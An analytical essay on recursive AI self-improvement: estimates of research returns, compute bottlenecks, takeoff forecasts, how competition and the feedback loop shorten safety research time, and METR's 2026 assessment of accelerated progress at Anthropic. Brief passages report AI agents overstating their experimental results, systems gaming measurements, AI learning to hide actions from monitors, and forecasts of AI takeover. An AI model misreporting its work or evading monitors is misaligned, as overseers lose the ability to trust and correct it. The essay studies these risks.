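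Researchers can lose a lot of practice time even if the loop slows down. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year, which they compare very roughly to the current yearly improvement in leading systems from all sources, including more chips. The value of r determines whether the bands keep getting shorter, but the initial jump in research labour can shorten the first few whatever r is.

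### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate for computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they say this figure calls for particular caution.

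Their better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Its central estimate of r for image-recognition programs was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for logic-puzzle solvers.

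Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. They first raise them to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the data leave out improvements made after a model's main training and because new abilities are worth more than efficiency alone. They lower the guess to about 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips is fixed, since past researchers had more computing power every year, which may explain some of their discoveries. The final range includes both loops that accelerate and loops that fade.

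Newer estimates are only slightly more certain. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts the central value of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. These estimates measure effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring one. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. Eth, Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic are among Chan's co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's argument.

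Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these values and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. That result depends on a questionable assumption that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Most models assume that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the rate and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The speed-up could also come sooner than calculated, because the calculation starts from the current pace and leaves out any initial jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

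### Years of progress in one year

The same group later tried to estimate how big an explosion would be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts at the point where AI can replace each researcher in a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The model takes three main inputs, and the paper gives a wide range for each:

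- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The value of r at the start is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limit.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than 3 years of AI progress into less than 1 year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than 10 years into less than 1. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software. Since they credit software with half of those gains, 3 years of AI progress requires 6 years of software progress.

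At 14 index points a year, three years of progress in one year would be 42 points, and a five-point band would last about six weeks. If 10 years of progress happened in one, the band would last 13 days. The first full reports on the July incident came seven weeks after it began, which is longer than the band would last in either case.

The model also has a more general growth law. Each doubling takes

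2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is lower if extra AI researchers duplicate work or run short of computing power for experiments. The simple law above is the case p = 1. If p is 0.5 and r is 2, a first doubling of 6 months is followed by doublings of 5.0, 4.2 and 3.6 months, so the acceleration is a good deal gentler.

The model represents the limit on software by lowering r a fixed amount with every doubling. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 30 doublings away, r falls by 0.04 each time and reaches 1 after five doublings. Even with p = 1, a doubling at that point takes about 70% as long as the first, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before. Sustained acceleration requires a high r and a distant limit, so with middling inputs the eightfold jump at the start contributes much more speed than the acceleration that follows.

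One criticism of the model is that it is more elaborate than its evidence allows. The estimate of the initial speed-up draws partly on a survey of five researchers. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would become, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When asked about each source of speed separately, they gave answers that averaged 14. The estimate of the distance to the limit has even less evidence behind it, and Davidson and Houlden admit that it involves a fair amount of guesswork. Running the simulation many times produces precise percentages but adds no information about these inputs.

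Davidson and Houlden largely accept this. They write "garbage in, garbage out" in their list of limitations, call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and put little faith in its specific numbers. They defend a looser conclusion, that over a year progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI. The threefold speed-up is the best supported of these claims, because it needs only a decent initial jump and an r that isn't very low.

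The 60% figure also describes only what a developer could do, because the scenario assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments, make sure the AI is safe or assess legal risks. The model therefore shows how short the bands would be if nobody took extra time to practise in them.

### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If the number of chips is fixed and the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each can run only a thousandth as many experiments. Whether this stops the feedback loop depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

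Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and computing power start equally important, and that labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. Total research effort grows about 270-fold if σ is 2, 32-fold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, more labour cannot raise it further.

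Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

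They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest computing power and researchers can replace each other. In the first version of the analysis, the companies did respond this way, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

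The second version counts experiments near the full size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without also adding large experiments.

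One version of the analysis therefore permits an explosion and the other practically rules it out, using the same data, so the study identifies the question that decides the matter but doesn't answer it. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a bigger problem for the second version, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The staff numbers also don't separate researchers from other employees.

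That question is whether developers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. There is some evidence that they can. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. This doesn't help if developers always need experiments close to the size of their best model, since both then become more efficient at the same rate. But AI researchers might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu assume away in their main conclusions.

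Some discoveries may be impossible to make on a small scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. If many algorithms are like this, past progress in software depended on growing stocks of chips, and the true r for a fixed stock is lower than historical estimates.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses how progress at Anthropic recently became roughly twice as fast, although the growth of computing power for training did not accelerate. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, in which extra research labour barely helps. It has little bearing on the moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times the current pace, and he still finds such bottlenecks very plausible. But even a cap like that would do little to protect time for practice.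 If it held progress to five times the recent rate, a 4.3-month band would last 26 days.

### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a larger AI workforce doesn't automatically shorten that. If each generation needs a full training run, there is a minimum time between generations, which leaves developers some time to study each one.

The time it takes to train a model does more to stop models from being replaced quickly than to stop them from skipping levels of capability. While one model trains, the AIs doing research keep finding improvements, which all go into the next one. Suppose software becomes 30 times as efficient between two training runs of two months each. The next model then gets 30 times the effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Safety researchers have had two months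 with the old model, but the new one may have skipped the level they needed to study.

The developer could also use part of the gain to finish sooner. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a developer uses a 30-fold improvement to train a model with 10 times the effective compute in a third of the time. The run takes 20 days instead of two months, and the step up from the previous model is smaller than if the whole gain had gone into effective compute. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time will delay an explosion but not prevent it. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers retrain from scratch and use some of their software progress to shorten runs, and their broad conclusion still held.

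Developers can also avoid long training runs by improving an existing model with further training or better tools. Nobody knows how far this can go. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would slow the loop, so both sides are still arguing about what is possible in principle.

### Research judgement

Besides writing code and running tests, research requires deciding which ideas are worth trying and whether a good result means anything. AI may improve more slowly at these decisions because it is hard to give it quick and reliable feedback on them.

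ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds a model around this difference. Researchers first test ideas on a small scale. They then try the best one at full scale, where only a share of the gain survives, and the model calls this share transfer. Finally, the improvement has to matter outside the test. Validity is how well the measured result reflects that real value. AI can practise predicting transfer, because a full-scale run soon shows whether it was right. Validity is harder to learn, since the evidence comes slowly from real use and a system can game the measurements in the meantime.

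In the model's main scenario, AI's judgement about transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but its judgement about validity improves by only 0.5. AI that beats top experts at nearly everything then arrives in February 2029. If validity judgement improves as fast as transfer judgement, the date moves to June 2027. This single assumption accounts for the 20-month gap, and ronbodkin chose the 0.5 figure rather than measuring it. The model is therefore most useful for showing how much the arrival date depends on judgement about validity, which hardly anyone has measured.

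Epoch AI has tested something close to this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a new training method without human help. The agents tried to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced the technique. They could run real experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

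GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so the full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), could not treat their results as a clean test of invention.

These results count against the view that AI could already do research alone. The overstated write-ups are especially important evidence, because a loop that runs on exaggerated findings would waste much of its effort. But the test covers only one invention, and a demanding one. The human method was a published success, and many other human ideas that year presumably failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. The experiment shows that judgement was still a bottleneck in October 2026, but it provides little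 evidence about how long it will remain one.

If AI's judgement lags behind its other skills, people may still have to make the important decisions. The feedback loop could then run no faster than they work, and they would stay familiar with the systems. But a company could also let AI make those decisions even though it makes them badly. Capabilities that are easy to measure would then improve quickly, while qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a model is honest, would get less reliable attention.

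### Forecasts of takeoff

Forecasters define takeoff differently. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the classic definition, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses two vague terms. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year after AI took over the intellectual work. By that measure, takeoff could be slow even if AI software improved quickly, because laboratories and factories would limit physical progress. For practice on intermediate systems, however, how fast the software improves matters most.

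The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026 after METR reported on the speed-up at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human team. The second is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. All of the forecasters expect the first milestone in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially, and they give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone who expects both in the same year must expect the second to follow the first within months.

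Three simple extrapolations support the date of the first milestone. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. None of the three includes any further speed-up from the loop, so the forecast doesn't depend wholly on a high r. But they rely heavily on recent data from one company, so they may all be wrong together.

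The project's more detailed model has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given a probability below 4% to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report. When they kept only the simulated histories that match this speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher moved to February 2027. They say they don't know why the model was wrong. It underestimated the speed-up, which is a reason to take fast scenarios seriously, but an error this large also makes it a weak guide to exact months.

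Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

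Davidson also thinks an explosion has become more likely, but he is less confident than the AI Futures Project. He divides the loop into three links. Compared with what he expected, better AI has supplied much more research labour, that labour has raised total research effort slightly more, and that effort has produced a bit more progress. Only the first link has changed a lot, and he concludes that it "could still go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

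Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automation will have even this effect. He argues that automating individual tasks doesn't automate the whole process of research, and that a more productive process doesn't always mean faster progress. He points out that software companies already let AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers, and that it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and so to remain a bottleneck, which he thinks is good for safety because it keeps people in control. His comparison is less convincing because AI research depends less on customers and old code than ordinary software does. AI companies can often test an improvement to a model within hours, so a smaller part of the work may need people.

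Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the loop is possible but thinks the evidence is thin. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep getting more out of a fixed stock of chips and data for many rounds. Both agree that even Erdil's probability is high enough that the world needs a plan.

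## What it would mean for one cause to dominate

Two people can agree about how strong the feedback loop is and still disagree about whether it matters more than competition, because they may be answering different questions. Someone who asks which explanation dominates may want to know:

- Which cause, if it went away, would give researchers more practice time back? A government choosing between policies needs this answer.
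- Which cause accounts for more of the acceleration so far?
- Which cause will shorten practice more at the most dangerous capability levels? Nobody has built systems at those levels, so any answer is a forecast.

The same cause need not come out ahead on all three.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers would have 24 months to practise on AI systems in some capability band if developers had no rivals and people did all the research. Competition alone would cut this to 12 months, the AI feedback loop alone to 8, and both together to 4.

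| | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback loop | 24 months | 12 months |
| Feedback loop | 8 months | 4 months |

The actual world is in the bottom right corner. Removing competition alone adds 4 months and removing the loop alone adds 8, so the loop is the better target for anyone who can remove only one. Removing both adds 20 months, which is 8 more than the separate gains combined.

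This makes it hard to say how many of the 20 lost months are due to competition. If we remove competition first, we attribute 4 months to it and the remaining 16 to the loop. If we remove the loop first, we attribute 8 months to it and the remaining 12 to competition. Both calculations are correct, so competition's share is either 20% or 60%, depending on which cause we remove first.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among several risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust accounts for only 10.0%. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) shows that the total is the same in any order,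 and describes how to average each factor's share over all possible orders. In the AI example, the average gives competition 8 months and the loop 12. This divides the total fairly, but a government that ended only competition would gain 4 months, not 8.

Another way round the problem is to compare ratios. Competition halves practice time in both rows of the table, and the loop cuts it to a third in both columns. Together they divide it by six. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so the shares are the same in either order:

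competition: ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 39%

feedback loop: ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 61%

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whether two causes interact can depend on whether we add or multiply their effects. Here, the causes interact when we measure their effects in months but not when we measure them as ratios. Ratios are better for describing how the causes work, but months are better for planning because a study that needs six months still needs six months when the band gets shorter.

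If one cause reverses the effect of the other, changing the scale cannot remove the interaction between them. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. Competition might behave like this if frequent releases gave researchers more useful practice while people did the research, but less once AI did it. Competition's percentage share of the shortfall in practice would then not be fixed on any scale.

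### If rivalry affects how hard the loop runs

The example so far assumes that a developer runs its loop equally hard with or without rivals. Suppose instead that a developer without rivals gives fewer chips to its AI researchers and takes time to check their work. The loop alone then leaves 16 months instead of 8, and the other three numbers stay the same.

Removing competition now adds 12 months, and removing the loop still adds 8, so competition has become the better target. In both versions, researchers actually have 4 months, with the same rivals and the same AI. The versions differ only in how a developer with a loop and no rivals would behave, so we can't tell which is right by measuring the current pace.

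The logarithmic shares are no longer fixed either. Competition gets 77% if we remove it first and 39% if we remove it second.

People who claim that slowing the race would help only with the first cause assume that the causes are independent, as in the original example. In that example, the loop still cuts practice time to a third after the race ends, from 24 months to 8. In the changed example, ending the race also weakens the loop, so it cuts practice time only from 24 months to 16. Even if the causes are independent, the loop reduces how much practice time a slower race would add. Ending the race adds 12 months without the loop but only 4 with it.

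Competition and AI feedback loops may not be independent causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the gain AI could bring to research if nothing limited its use from the gain a developer actually gets, which depends on how the developer organises its work. The paper's model also includes a delay before each improvement makes research more productive. A company rushing to beat competitors could shorten that delay by cutting reviews, even without a better AI system.

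*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) likewise treats the speed of takeoff as partly a choice. With strong international cooperation, the plan is for ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. If the leading company has to rely on its own lead, the plan allows for two to nine months. These are plans rather than measurements, but they show how much the pace of the same technology might depend on politics.

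Ferguson and colleagues describe a similar dependence in medicine. A better diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so later treatment for blood pressure prevents fewer strokes. Calculations that ignore the effect of diet on blood pressure can bias the share of prevention credited to each. Similarly, anyone who removes rivalry from a model of AI progress but leaves the feedback loop at full strength may underestimate rivalry's effect.

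The loop could also intensify competition. If the first company to automate its research might gain a lead that nobody else can close, winning is worth more and rivals will hurry more. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, reports that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. The changed example fits this explanation just as well, since competition halves practice time without the loop and quarters it with the loop. The four numbers show that the causes strengthen each other, but not which one acts on the other.

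Ending competition might strengthen the loop. A company with rivals has to use many of its chips to serve customers, while one with a secure income might put more of them into research. If the loop alone left 6 months to practice on intermediate systems, ending competition would add only 2 months.

### Explaining the acceleration so far

A cause can greatly shorten practice without explaining any recent acceleration. In the earlier invented case, rivalry raises a developer's pace from 10 points a year to 14. If that happened some years ago and AI has now doubled the pace to 28, AI accounts for all of the recent acceleration. But the time spent in a five-point band has fallen by 3.9 months in total, and rivalry, which came first, accounts for 1.7 of those months.

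Conversely, removing the loop could give researchers more time in each band even if AI research were not accelerating. Cotra describes a sceptical view in which AI automation may be necessary just to keep technology advancing at its old pace, when it would otherwise have stagnated. If that were true of AI research, the loop would explain no acceleration, but removing it would still slow progress.

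Anthropic's safety policy contains a practical test of what caused the acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

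The test does not depend on why a company automated its research. A company could meet both conditions because its rivals pushed it to automate quickly. AI would then account for the acceleration, but ending the competition might still be the best way to slow it.

Which cause dominates also depends on the period examined. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but finds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (as reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

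### The most dangerous levels

The loop may be weak in one band and strong in the next. Suppose that in the original example, where the causes are independent, there is a lower band in which the loop divides practice time by only 1.2. If competition still halves practice time, researchers have 10 months. Removing competition adds 10 months, and removing the loop adds 2. In the higher band, where the loop divides practice time by 3, removing competition adds 4 months and removing the loop adds 8. A government that studied only the lower band would target competition in the higher band too, even though removing the loop would add more time there.

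However, the loop need not keep getting stronger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computation, the total would only halve. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

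A loop that accounts for most of today's acceleration could therefore stall before AI reaches the most dangerous levels, unless AI also starts to improve the remaining parts. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In September 2026, they roughly calculated that the loop was below that threshold but getting stronger.

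### Cases that test the distinction

A strong feedback loop explains how a developer with no rivals could pass through several bands in a few months, but not why it would choose to. The developer could instead wait a year before using each new model in its research. If it hurries because it fears that a rival will appear, competition is still part of the cause. If it just wants profits or medical discoveries sooner, the remaining cause is impatience, which no agreement between companies would remove.

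If there were many rivals and no loop, the rivals could still hurry through the bands by buying more chips and hiring more people, and ending the competition would restore most of the lost time. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) comes fairly close to this case. It describes two or three leading laboratories and self-improvement that is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. But Lambert also expects coding assistants to contribute to a year or more of rapid progress, so there is still a weak loop.

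A sudden jump may come from neither competition nor the AI feedback loop. Suppose a university researcher publishes an algorithm that lets every developer gain 10 points in one step. Developers could then skip a five-point band even if both causes were removed. A developer that wanted a system at the skipped level could still use the new algorithm to train a smaller model.

A much larger training run is harder to classify, because the classification depends on where the money came from and why the company spent it. A company that buys chips to beat a rival is responding to competition. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips are used to train better AI. A company without rivals could run this loop too. The loop doesn't require AI to do research, so it falls outside the feedback explanation,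 although it would speed up progress in much the same way.

Some capabilities might also appear abruptly while general progress stays smooth. An AI's ability to hide its actions from monitors could go from useless to reliable within a single index point. At 14 points a year, progress would cover that point in 26 days. Halving the pace would add only another 26 days, since the period is short mainly because the ability develops over such a narrow range.

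Progress can also speed up because companies change how they use their chips. *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can raise that share from small to large only once. METR found that progress at Anthropic was still fast in October 2026, which suggests that the slowdown had not arrived there or that help from AI had made up for it.

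Combining companies' figures can create an apparent acceleration even when no company speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined growth rate therefore rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Similarly, when a company whose capability score is gaining 14 points a year overtakes one gaining 10, the frontier's rate jumps from 10 to 14.

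### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different things, and researchers can look for these:

| What to measure | Competition predicts | The feedback loop predicts | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and staff | Faster growth | No particular change | Higher revenue from better AI |
| Testing of each model | Less, especially when a rival is close | No change, unless testers can't keep up | Better automated tests |
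| Progress per unit of input | No particular change | More | A new algorithm found by people |
| Gap between internal and public models | A smaller gap, since delays lose sales | A growing gap | Security concerns or government limits |
| Type of improvement | Whatever helps to win customers | Mostly what AI can check cheaply | Differences in available data |

Researchers can measure progress per unit of input with the same ratio of growth rates used to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in human researchers, computing for experiments and computing used to run AI for research, weighted by each input's share of spending.

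Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on people and the rest on chips. If its staff grows by 60% a year and its computing power by 120%, its research effort grows by 100%. If its algorithms also become 100% more efficient each year, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 1. If efficiency growth rises to 200% while staff and chips grow as before, the ratio becomes 2, and hiring more people and buying more chips can't explain the change. If effort growth doubled as well, the ratio would stay at 1, which is what competition would produce. The method assumes steady growth, so a sudden change in spending can distort the result for a while.

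The result depends heavily on which inputs analysts count. If they count only the people and chips that a company pays for, AI systems that are better at research raise the ratio. If they also count AI's work as labour, research effort rises instead, and the loop's contribution is counted as part of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research, so outsiders can't yet do the full calculation.

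Any acceleration in progress, including one that competition causes, widens the gap in points between a company's internal and public models, even if the delay before release stays the same. With a three-month delay, the internal models are 3.5 points ahead when progress runs at 14 points a year, and 7 points ahead when it runs at 28. A lengthening delay is better evidence for the feedback loop, because it may mean that the company finds its best model more valuable for research than for sale.

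An acceleration may not show up in public models at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation fails once the internal models are included.

The predicted effects of competition and the loop can also all appear together. If rivalry makes a company automate its research sooner, spending rises, testing shrinks and each unit of input yields more progress. Measurements might then correctly show that AI did most of the extra work, but not whether the company would have used so much AI without rivals.

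## What measurements show about the source of the 2026 speed-up

The most direct evidence about what sped up AI progress in 2026 comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was accelerating its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

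### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

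The estimate depends on the choice of analysis even more than the interval suggests. METR's alternative methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

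Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica points out that it may not apply to more complex work, which includes much research.

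### How METR credited AI

METR guesses that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 14 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be 26.6 points a year, or 12.6 more. At 80%, AI would account for about 10 of the additional points and everything else for about 2.5, so the pace without AI's contribution would be about 16.5 points a year.

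METR had data on training compute and headcount, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That alone doesn't show that AI caused it, since more researchers, more experiments or better data could also have contributed. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the project nor saw the full version, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached that conclusion from its data.

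The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition is therefore one reason outsiders can't tell how strong the feedback loop is.

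Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also stressed that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Nobody has measured the 80% figure, but it deserves some weight because it is the informed judgement of people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

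METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing reply as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

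The August risk report received a somewhat better review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic moved closer to this view in November. Cotra quotes a securities filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

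### From more code to more research

Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to start with researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, asked how much this sped up Anthropic's research overall.

Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does:

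research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI helped them. If a is one half and AI doesn't help with their other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, as if every researcher worked 2.8 times as fast.

This result barely changes if code can replace other research work more easily, or less easily, than the formula assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work once coding gets easier. To still produce 8 times as much code, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so their code output can rise eightfold when AI makes each hour of coding only about four times as productive.

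The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for their completed tasks when they could use AI. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, and researchers work only 1.6 times as fast, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion for reasons like these.

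The timing fits METR's account fairly well. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If AI caused the acceleration through coding, it should have contributed less in late 2025 than in 2026, and METR believes it did.

The size of the speed-up fits less well. Cotra works backwards from the doubling of progress to the increase in research labour it would require. Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in capabilities, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times.

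Under the same assumptions, Kwa's figure of a 2.5-times speed-up for researchers implies that algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast. If algorithms supply between half and two thirds of the growth in capabilities, overall progress is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. An earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* was lower, with engineers working 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.15 times as fast.

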